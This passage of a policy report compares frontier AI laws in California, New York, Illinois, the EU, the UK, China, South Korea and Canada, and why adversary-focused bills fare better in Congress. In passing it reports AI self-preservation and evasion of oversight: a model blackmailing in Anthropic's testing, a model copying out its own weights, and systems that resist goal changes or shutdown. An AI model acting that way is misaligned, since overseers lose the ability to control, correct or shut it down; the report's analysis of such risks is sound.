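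From 2028, each large developer must also pay an independent firm to audit it every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the documents it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a judgment that SB 1047's ban would have required the developer to get right. Illinois regulators will still have the auditor's findings in addition to the developer's own account of what it does, which is what California regulators must largely rely on.

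Auditing was also the main point of dispute. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, was still concerned about it after the Senate voted, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate on 21 May and 110–0 in the House on 27 May. Democrats held 40 seats in the Senate and 78 in the House, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted for the bill. Eleven Republicans sponsored it, including the party's leader in each chamber, but seven of the eight Republican senators among them added their names only after the Senate had passed it.

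SB 315 had been an almost empty bill since January 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first AI amendment on 11 May 2026, and both chambers had approved the amended bill 16 days later. Illinois House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch was its first sponsor in that chamber, whereas U.S. House Speaker Mike Johnson would not schedule a vote on the federal bills.

### Why these laws passed

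The two California bills can be compared fairly directly because Wiener wrote both, Newsom decided on both and Democrats controlled the legislature each time. SB 53 named loss of control more prominently than SB 1047 had, so the subject itself did not make the earlier bill unacceptable. SB 53 differed mainly in imposing lighter duties and in having the endorsement of a developer, Anthropic. The company said that it would prefer a federal standard but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one.

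It's hard to separate those two causes, because developers are more likely to support a law that requires less of them. In Illinois they also seem to have influenced the text. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that lawmakers wanted to establish a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Tech Jacks Solutions, a minor source, says the sponsor negotiated amendments with Anthropic and Senate Republicans, among others. A company that already follows California's rules loses little if Illinois copies them, and it avoids a different and possibly stricter law.

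California's legislature passed SB 1047, and New York's legislature passed a bill that banned dangerous releases. Both bills were stricter than the governors would accept. Members of Congress may be different, but these states' records give no reason to assume that legislators will reject strong duties whenever the danger is loss of control.

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all three states, which probably helped the laws pass because they could schedule votes and didn't need Republican support. But one-party control can't explain why so many Republicans in Illinois and New York voted yes. Those votes suggest that Republican opposition in Washington owes more to Trump and the congressional leadership than to the party's general outlook.

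The framing is the hardest factor to isolate. Listing the dangers together surely made agreement easier, but none of these states has tried to pass a frontier AI law that mentions only loss of control. Their legislators also couldn't choose freely between the two framings, because export controls are a federal matter and a state senator who is worried about China can't write a chip ban. These laws show that a bill can pass without mentioning a foreign adversary, but not that the loss-of-control framing works as well as the adversary framing when legislators can use either.

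### Preemption

Congress could override all three laws, in whole or in part. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject, whether or not it sets federal rules of its own.

In the first recent attempt to override state AI laws, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them as part of a large budget bill in 2025. The moratorium would have put almost nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove it from the bill. Republican leaders later considered adding preemption to the defence bill for fiscal 2026, from which the GAIN AI Act was also dropped, but could not get enough support.

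President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them. The order could not override a state law by itself, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, so the administration would have to win in court or act through an agency. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

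The 269-page Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026) adds in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would have written existing federal programmes into law. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all deal with development, so they would have been among the first affected. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act kept a form of preemption, and the unpublished Senate draft would also override state laws.

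For someone worried about loss of control, the merits of suspending state laws depend on what replaces them. Twice-yearly federal audits would be stricter than anything in California's or New York's laws. But a suspension could take effect immediately, while federal agencies might need years to write and enforce their own rules.

California and Illinois have both planned for federal AI rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but only for federal rules that include independent audits. SB 53 also preempts any rules on catastrophic AI risk that California's cities and counties adopted from 2025 onwards.

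By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals, and the three state laws still stood. The dispute had moved partly to the courts. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the executive order and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law. That slightly overstates the limit, because an agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation if Congress has given it the power. Congress has not yet passed such a statute for frontier AI. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, disagree about whether stronger federal rules would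 be worth giving up the state ones.

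## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China treat the two dangers

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its official guide to that duty lists loss of control among them. British governments have promised a law on frontier AI since 2024 but have not introduced one. Ministers have recently tried to cover part of the subject in a cybersecurity bill. Chinese officials have warned about models that deceive people or copy themselves, mostly in technical standards and guidance.

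### The EU passes a general category

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It treated AI much as EU law treats lifts or toys, with stricter safety requirements for riskier uses, so software for screening job applicants would face more rules than a spam filter. That scheme had no obvious place for a model that could do both jobs. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, began adding rules for such models. Near the end of the talks, France, Germany and Italy argued against making these rules binding, partly to protect European developers, but the negotiators kept a version of the binding rules in the December 2023 deal.

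The act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because many people use the model or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. The act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

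The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. None of these provisions mentions loss of control. That subject comes up in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain the legislators' reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 110* notes that international approaches have identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, in a long list that includes weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation.

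The negotiators almost certainly took the phrase about control from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments including both the United States and China had signed at a British summit five weeks before the deal. Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote the same words from the declaration in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. The coding rule for American bills covers only provisions with legal force, so under that rule the threat in the AI Act is coded as systemic risk in general, with a note about loss of control.

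The European Parliament approved the act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. No frontier AI bill in the US Congress has come close to that result. But the vote is weak evidence of how members regarded loss of control, because they were voting on 113 articles at once, including a ban on social scoring, limits on facial recognition and rules for recruitment software. A member could have supported the act for any of those provisions without considering recital 110.

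The EU's AI Act barely addresses hostile states. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Separate EU laws cover export controls and foreign investment screening. A developer that offers a model in the EU has the same duties whether it is based in San Francisco, Paris or Hangzhou.

### Independent experts fill it in

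The act left the practical details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, and they finished about nine months later, in July 2025, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One of the chairs, Yoshua Bengio, had told the US Senate in 2023 that loss of control might become possible within a few years.

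Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals among the possible sources.

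For each risk, the developer must analyse how the harm might come about, test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that the assessment will often require methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out.

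The code is more demanding than California's law, which has a similar list but largely lets developers decide how much attention each danger gets. A developer that signs the code has to assess loss of control separately at every stage. But the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a lot still depends on its judgement and on how hard the Commission's AI Office is prepared to question it.

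The code would probably also have covered the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it expressly counts a model copying out its own weights as such a breach.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk comes from the act, so Meta must still show the AI Office that it complies by some other adequate means. If it ignored loss of control, it would struggle to explain why a danger that the recital mentions and its competitors all test for didn't count as a systemic risk.

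Parliament and the Council passed a general category, and experts then chose the four risks that belonged in it without a vote by any legislature. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives endorsed the result. Bengio and the other chairs could give loss of control the same standing as biological weapons because they didn't need a majority for it. A later code could also drop loss of control without anyone amending the act.

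### What the EU enforces now

The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, gives 2 August 2025 as the date when the rules for general-purpose models and the act's penalties began to apply. But the article on fines for developers of these models took effect a year later, along with the Commission's powers to enforce the developers' duties.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers of models that were on the market before August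 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of the rest of the act was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to DLA Piper. The EU has since postponed many of its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, after industry complained that the standards weren't ready. It did not postpone the rules on systemic risk. So the provisions that cover loss of control came into force before many of the consumer protections that were the act's original purpose.

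### Britain renames its institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At the time, the institute's remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely.

On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, attributes the new name to a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release does not mention loss of control. It quotes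 Kyle on protecting citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", which describes misuse.

Ten days later he gave Parliament a fuller account. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He said Britain could not "afford to ignore them" and that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks. Kyle (2025) repeated the point in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He also wrote that the change brought the government into line with what the public expected of such a body, and that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". He meant that the institute should test models from any country, whether or not their developers had published the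 weights.

eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the renaming a significant departure from the original mandate, but Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" and that it had always had these priorities. Kyle seems to have been right about loss of control, because a few months later the institute started a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. But bias had been in the 2023 remit, and Kyle now assigned it to other parts of his department. Unlike loss of control, bias could not count as a security risk in the government's view.

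AI Now, an American research organization critical of the technology industry, objected to the change for a different reason. It saw the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, even though weaknesses in such models could themselves endanger national security. The press release doesn't quite support this reading, as it describes the partnership as a way to assess risks. But working closely with the ministry may make it harder for the institute to criticize how the ministry uses AI.

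### The missing bill, and superintelligence

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its programme, the new government said more cautiously that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. No bill followed, and press reports in February 2025, around the time of the renaming, said ministers had delayed it partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. At the next King's Speech, in May 2026, the government carried over its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), but there was still no separate law for frontier developers.

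Many members of both Houses wanted the government to keep its promise. By December 2025 more than 100 of them, from several parties, had backed a statement organized by Control AI, which campaigns for strict regulation. The statement warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Des Browne, a Labour peer and former defence secretary, compared the danger to the arrival of nuclear weapons. These members used the language of national security to describe a technology that might escape everybody's control, whoever built it.

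In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had similarly warned of future autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A House of Lords Library briefing quotes a question that cited this warning and asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". Peers could therefore cite an intelligence agency when they raised loss of control, while members of Congress who raised it mostly had to rely on researchers and AI companies.

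But an MP risks very little by signing a statement, and neither the statement nor the Lords question required the government to do anything. British ministers control most of the time available for legislation and normally have a majority in the Commons, so a proposal without the government's backing will usually fail even if many members like it. Cross-party support is therefore a less reliable sign that a bill will pass than it is in Washington.

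### AI in the cyber bill

These members could propose amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates the security duties of organizations that run essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water, and of some of their suppliers.

In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative frontbencher, proposed a change to the clause on reporting incidents. The text in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) refers to new kinds of failure in "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning", including failures caught in time, so it would cover accidents that involved no attacker. Another proposal, recorded in Hansard's report of a June Commons debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), clearly had a foreign-adversary framing. It would have required the government to review the national security risks of foreign states owning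 or controlling the organizations that the bill covers.

The boldest amendment came from a Labour MP. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The word "operational" would let ministers act when a system had gone wrong, even if no enemy had caused the failure. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI backed the amendment, which was for cases where AI posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

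The power would have had a serious gap, because most frontier models run largely on servers abroad, which a British minister can't switch off. It would have been more useful against a copy of a model running in Britain, for example one whose weights anybody can download. The idea outlasted Sobel's amendment. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were still asking in September for emergency shutdown powers.

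In October, the minister for AI said in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that ministers were considering how the bill could protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". They were looking at near-miss reporting, much as Spencer had proposed in February. The government was also planning its response to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and a taskforce under Lord Vallance would report to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI more widely. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defined loss of control as the risk that autonomous systems "evade human oversight". In the same release, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

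Most of Narayan's statement was nevertheless about attacks. He announced an extension of a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in government software, and said in the press release that he wanted Britain to be one of the hardest countries to attack with AI. In its plans, the government treated loss of control as one more threat to hospitals and power stations. Four days earlier, Breese (2026) had reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

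Ministers tabled their own amendment on 19 October, and accounts of it vary a good deal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation after industry consultation. Smith's (2026) opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models and penalize those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model.

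Both accounts could be true, because a power with a modest purpose can still be broad, and its real scope depends on later regulations. Smith's complaint about procedure is strong, because the amendment arrived at the last substantive stage for changes and Smith expected a single day of real scrutiny. The process was close to the EU's method, in that Parliament would pass a general power and officials would decide afterwards what it meant for developers. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

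### The British position in December 2026

A Commons committee of seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats then told the government that this was not enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to access models, control how developers use them internally before release, require incident reports or halt a deployment.

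The AI Security Institute can't fill these gaps because it is not a regulator. It tests models before release only when companies agree, and a company doesn't have to act if the institute's findings differ from its own assessment. The committee wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new criminal offences for misuse, and an international convention. It listed misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks as dangers in the same sentence. It also worried about Chinese models with downloadable weights, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released.

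Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a new AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. His main argument was that Britain might lose access to the best models if it regulated them. He added that much of the race was between the United States and China, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials feared that the institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

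Reynolds objected that Britain depends on companies it can't compel. Unlike President Trump in September, he did not deny the danger. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a frontier law and the UK does not, but EU rules on privacy and competition may account for part of the gap of about four percentage points. These figures suggest that a law would cause some delays, but not a general cut-off. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so companies would lose less by leaving it, and a delay to the one model that best finds security flaws could matter more than the average suggests.

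Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That same week, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm, but the minister responsible for business was resisting a legal duty to provide such scrutiny.

Smith reads the October amendment as letting ministers require developers to test their models, which is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's position. Reynolds may have been ruling out only a separate law and a general duty to test. If the cyber bill's powers are as wide as Smith thinks, the government could still regulate some frontier developers as suppliers to power companies and hospitals.

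### China's standards and its cybersecurity law

Chinese officials have written about loss of control several times, in documents of varying legal force. Wasil and Durgin's collection of public statements quotes a 2024 security standard for generative AI from TC260, a national technical committee. It requires companies offering generative AI services to pay close attention to long-term risks and to treat with caution any model with the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".

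The same standard is much more specific about political content. It lists material that incites subversion of the state, harms the national interest or promotes separatism. If a user enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company must suspend that user's service. The standard has no comparable instruction for a model that starts copying itself, and "treat with caution" is too vague to tell a company what to do.

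TC260 standards are not laws, but companies use this one to prepare for security assessments. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many public chatbots to go through such an assessment.

The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses loss of control more directly. Its first version, in September 2024, raised the possibility of AI competing with humanity for control. The second, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it does not break the law.

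In October 2025, China's national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article supports research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't mention loss of control. As in the EU, legislators wrote about risk in general terms and a body of experts named the specific dangers. However, the EU's list spells out a duty that carries heavy fines, while the Chinese article mostly describes what the state intends to do.

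Votes in China's National People's Congress can't show which framing works better. The congress has nearly 3,000 members, and a standing committee of fewer than 200 passes most laws between the congress's annual sessions. China's eight minor parties accept the leadership of the Communist Party, and officials settle most disagreements before a bill reaches a vote. Near-unanimous approval is therefore normal whatever the subject, and it isn't comparable to the 369–22 vote on the Remote Access Security Act, where members were free to vote no.

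Bills in Congress are public from the day they are introduced, so outsiders can see that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill stalled while a chip bill moved. Chinese officials may have drafted stronger rules on loss of control and dropped them, and outsiders would seldom know. Chinese texts are better judged by which body issued them, whether they bind anyone, how precise they are and whether later versions go further. By those measures, Chinese concern about loss of control has grown since 2024, but binding obligations have not kept up.

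Wasil and Durgin also quote several Chinese scientists who fear catastrophe from AI. Bingxing Fang, a cybersecurity expert, wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" could turn against people. The quotations are evidence that this fear is respectable in China, including among people who advise the government. They don't establish how common it is, because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they call their own method subjective.

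### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, weeks after the president's brief declaration of martial law caused a political crisis. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favour. The act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ operations, to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to have a system for responding to safety incidents. The act refers to safety in general and does not mention loss of control or a foreign adversary. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The near-unanimous vote shows that a safety law can pass easily in a divided legislature, at least when, like this one, it requires little and includes substantial support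 for the AI industry.

Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It dealt with harm and biased output from "high-impact" systems, and a minister later offered amendments to cover general-purpose models. Bengio urged a House of Commons committee in February 2024 to pass the bill quickly because AI was advancing so fast. The committee was still working on the bill when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and the bill lapsed. Its failure is weak evidence about framing, because members had many other objections, including that the bill left most of its important terms to later regulations. The EU and South Korea also left key details for later, but their laws passed.

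The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Danger named | Legal force | Who chose the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Systemic risk in the AI Act, with control and alignment in a recital; loss of control, weapons, cyber offence and manipulation in the code | Act binding, with fines available since August 2026; code voluntary | Parliament and Council negotiators for the act; independent experts for the code |
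| United Kingdom | Cyberattacks and loss of control, in the government's plans for the cyber bill | No frontier AI law; Commons considered Lords amendments to the cyber bill in November 2026 | Ministers, after proposals from MPs and peers |
| China | Deception, self-replication and self-modification in a 2024 standard; loss of control in a 2025 framework; AI risk in general in the Cybersecurity Law | Law binding but general; framework is guidance; companies use the standard to prepare for mandatory assessments | TC260 for the standard and framework; the legislature's standing committee for the law |
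| South Korea | Safety risks of very large models | Binding since January 2026, with small fines and a grace period | National Assembly; government for the computing threshold |
| Canada | Harm and biased output from high-impact systems | None; the bill lapsed in January 2025 | Government |

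## Why the adversary framing has the advantage

The adversary framing has a clear lead mainly in the US Congress, where several bills aimed at China have advanced but neither chamber has voted on a loss-of-control bill. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted rules that cover loss of control without needing to invoke a foreign adversary. A good explanation has to account for both Congress and these exceptions.

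The adversary framing's advantage has four plausible explanations. A foreign enemy may make a better story, Congress may already have established ways to act against one, voters may worry more about China than about runaway AI, or adversary bills may cost American companies less.

### A harm with a culprit

The American political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that people see a bad situation as bad luck rather than a political problem until they believe that human action caused it and that government could do something about it. Politicians, companies and campaigners therefore compete to tell causal stories, or accounts of who did what to whom. An accepted story settles whom to blame, who should pay and who gets the power to fix the problem.

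*Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of a policy textbook, names Stone's four types of cause: intentional, inadvertent, mechanical and accidental. Stone sorts them by whether someone guided the action and whether anyone meant the result. For AI, they might look like this:

| Type of cause | Action | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Deliberate | Intended | A hostile state uses a model to attack a power grid |
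| Inadvertent | Deliberate | Unintended | A developer trains a model, which then escapes its controls |
| Mechanical | Unguided | Intended | An attack program keeps spreading as its author designed it to |
| Accidental | Unguided | Unintended | Lightning knocks out a data centre |

In a foreign-adversary story, a villain intends the harm, and the obvious remedy is to keep the weapon out of the villain's hands. Loss of control is usually a story of inadvertent harm, a side effect of a model that the developer trained on purpose and many people want. A lawmaker who tells this story has to ask a well-meaning company to take expensive precautions against something that may never happen.

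Discussions at the 2025 hearings tended to turn to someone to blame. For example, Jack Clark's account of blackmail by Anthropic's own model became a warning about Chinese AI.

However, Congress has often legislated against harm that nobody intended. In 1937 an American company accidentally killed about 100 people by selling a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

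That law followed a disaster, and the AI incidents of July 2026 did far less damage. An enemy may matter most when there has been no disaster yet, because hostile intent is a reason to act before anyone gets hurt.

Supporters of regulation could also cast the developers as the culprits. The textbook's examples of intentional causes include companies that chose higher profits over controlling pollution. A company that builds a product it thinks might wipe out humanity is a fairly similar case.

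The public might well accept this story. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic that September also gave the story plenty of publicity, but it didn't lead to a vote in Congress.

Stone's theory is mainly about how problems get onto the agenda. It helps explain why members talk so readily about China and why Mark Beall, a witness, preferred "weaponize" to "misuse". But by September 2026 loss of control was on the agenda too, so something else must have stopped it going further.

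### The machinery Congress already has

An adversary bill can usually start from existing law. The Remote Access Security Act mostly inserts two words into a 2018 statute that the Commerce Department already enforces. The relevant committees and the route through the defence bill also already exist.

Sponsors of loss-of-control bills had to design much more. They needed a legal definition of the danger, a rule about which companies the bill covered, and an agency to enforce it. The four published bills name four different departments, and each choice gives someone a reason to object, even among people who agree about the danger.

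The state laws fit this explanation well. State legislators have no export-control law or defence bill to amend, so the adversary framing starts with no advantage among them.

Congress built this machinery partly because members were already worried about China. The House created its China committee for that reason. The machinery keeps the subject on the agenda, but it can't be the original cause of the concern.

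The defence bill can also include other subjects. The December 2026 draft includes a forestry act, and a year earlier Republican leaders considered using the defence bill to override state AI laws. They could probably have found room for a loss-of-control bill if they had wanted one. The GAIN AI Act took the same legislative route as the other chip measures and still failed. The route therefore better explains how favoured bills pass than why leaders favour them.

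### What voters want

If Congress were simply following public opinion, it would probably have passed a safety law by now. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When asked to choose among four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

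Americans also seem to care more about human control of AI than about competing with China. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

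*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control but differed more over competition with other countries. In Congress, however, a bill aimed at China won a huge majority from both parties.

Some results do favour the adversary framing. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. But "humans" could mean criminals or American companies as well as the Chinese government, so the result supports Stone's point about culprits more than it shows a special fear of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

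The public-opinion explanation works better if it concerns Republican voters specifically, since Republicans controlled Congress. A Politico poll from September 2026 found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce the risk. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Speaker Mike Johnson's warning about losing ground to China would presumably appeal to them.

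Even so, Republicans in general are open to regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of them thought AI was developing too quickly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an August survey in which 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted AI strictly regulated. A Republican leader who blocks a safety bill may please the president's most loyal supporters, but is probably not following the party's voters as a whole.

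Support for caution may depend a good deal on how a question is worded. A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 8 in 10 chose careful development. Both this question and Politico's mentioned foreign competition, but only Politico's required people who chose caution to accept that America might fall behind. Support for caution was much weaker in Politico's poll.

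This comparison is only suggestive, because the polls were nine months apart and used different samples. A proper experiment would randomly split one sample and give each half a different wording. If support for a safety rule were much lower when the question mentioned falling behind China, that would be good evidence that the adversary framing can turn people against domestic regulation.

Support for a policy doesn't always affect how people vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. When so few people think either party is better, leaders have little to gain by acting or to fear from delay. That may explain how Congress could ignore such large majorities, but it doesn't explain why chip bills did better, since it would apply to them as well.

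Voters did act on one AI issue in November 2026, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Data centres affect local electricity and water, and a ballot measure lets people vote against them directly. People have no similar way to vote for a federal testing programme.

### Who pays, and who lobbies

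A loss-of-control bill puts nearly all its costs on a handful of rich American developers, which gives them a reason to resist it, while its benefits would be spread across everyone else. An export control also hurts American sellers, but part of the burden falls on Chinese customers, who have much less influence in Washington.

AI companies are spending more on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

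Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign finance laws, estimates in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Many of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Two rival networks of super PACs account for most of the activity. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend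 the money on elections.

Supporters of AI regulation also have considerable money, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

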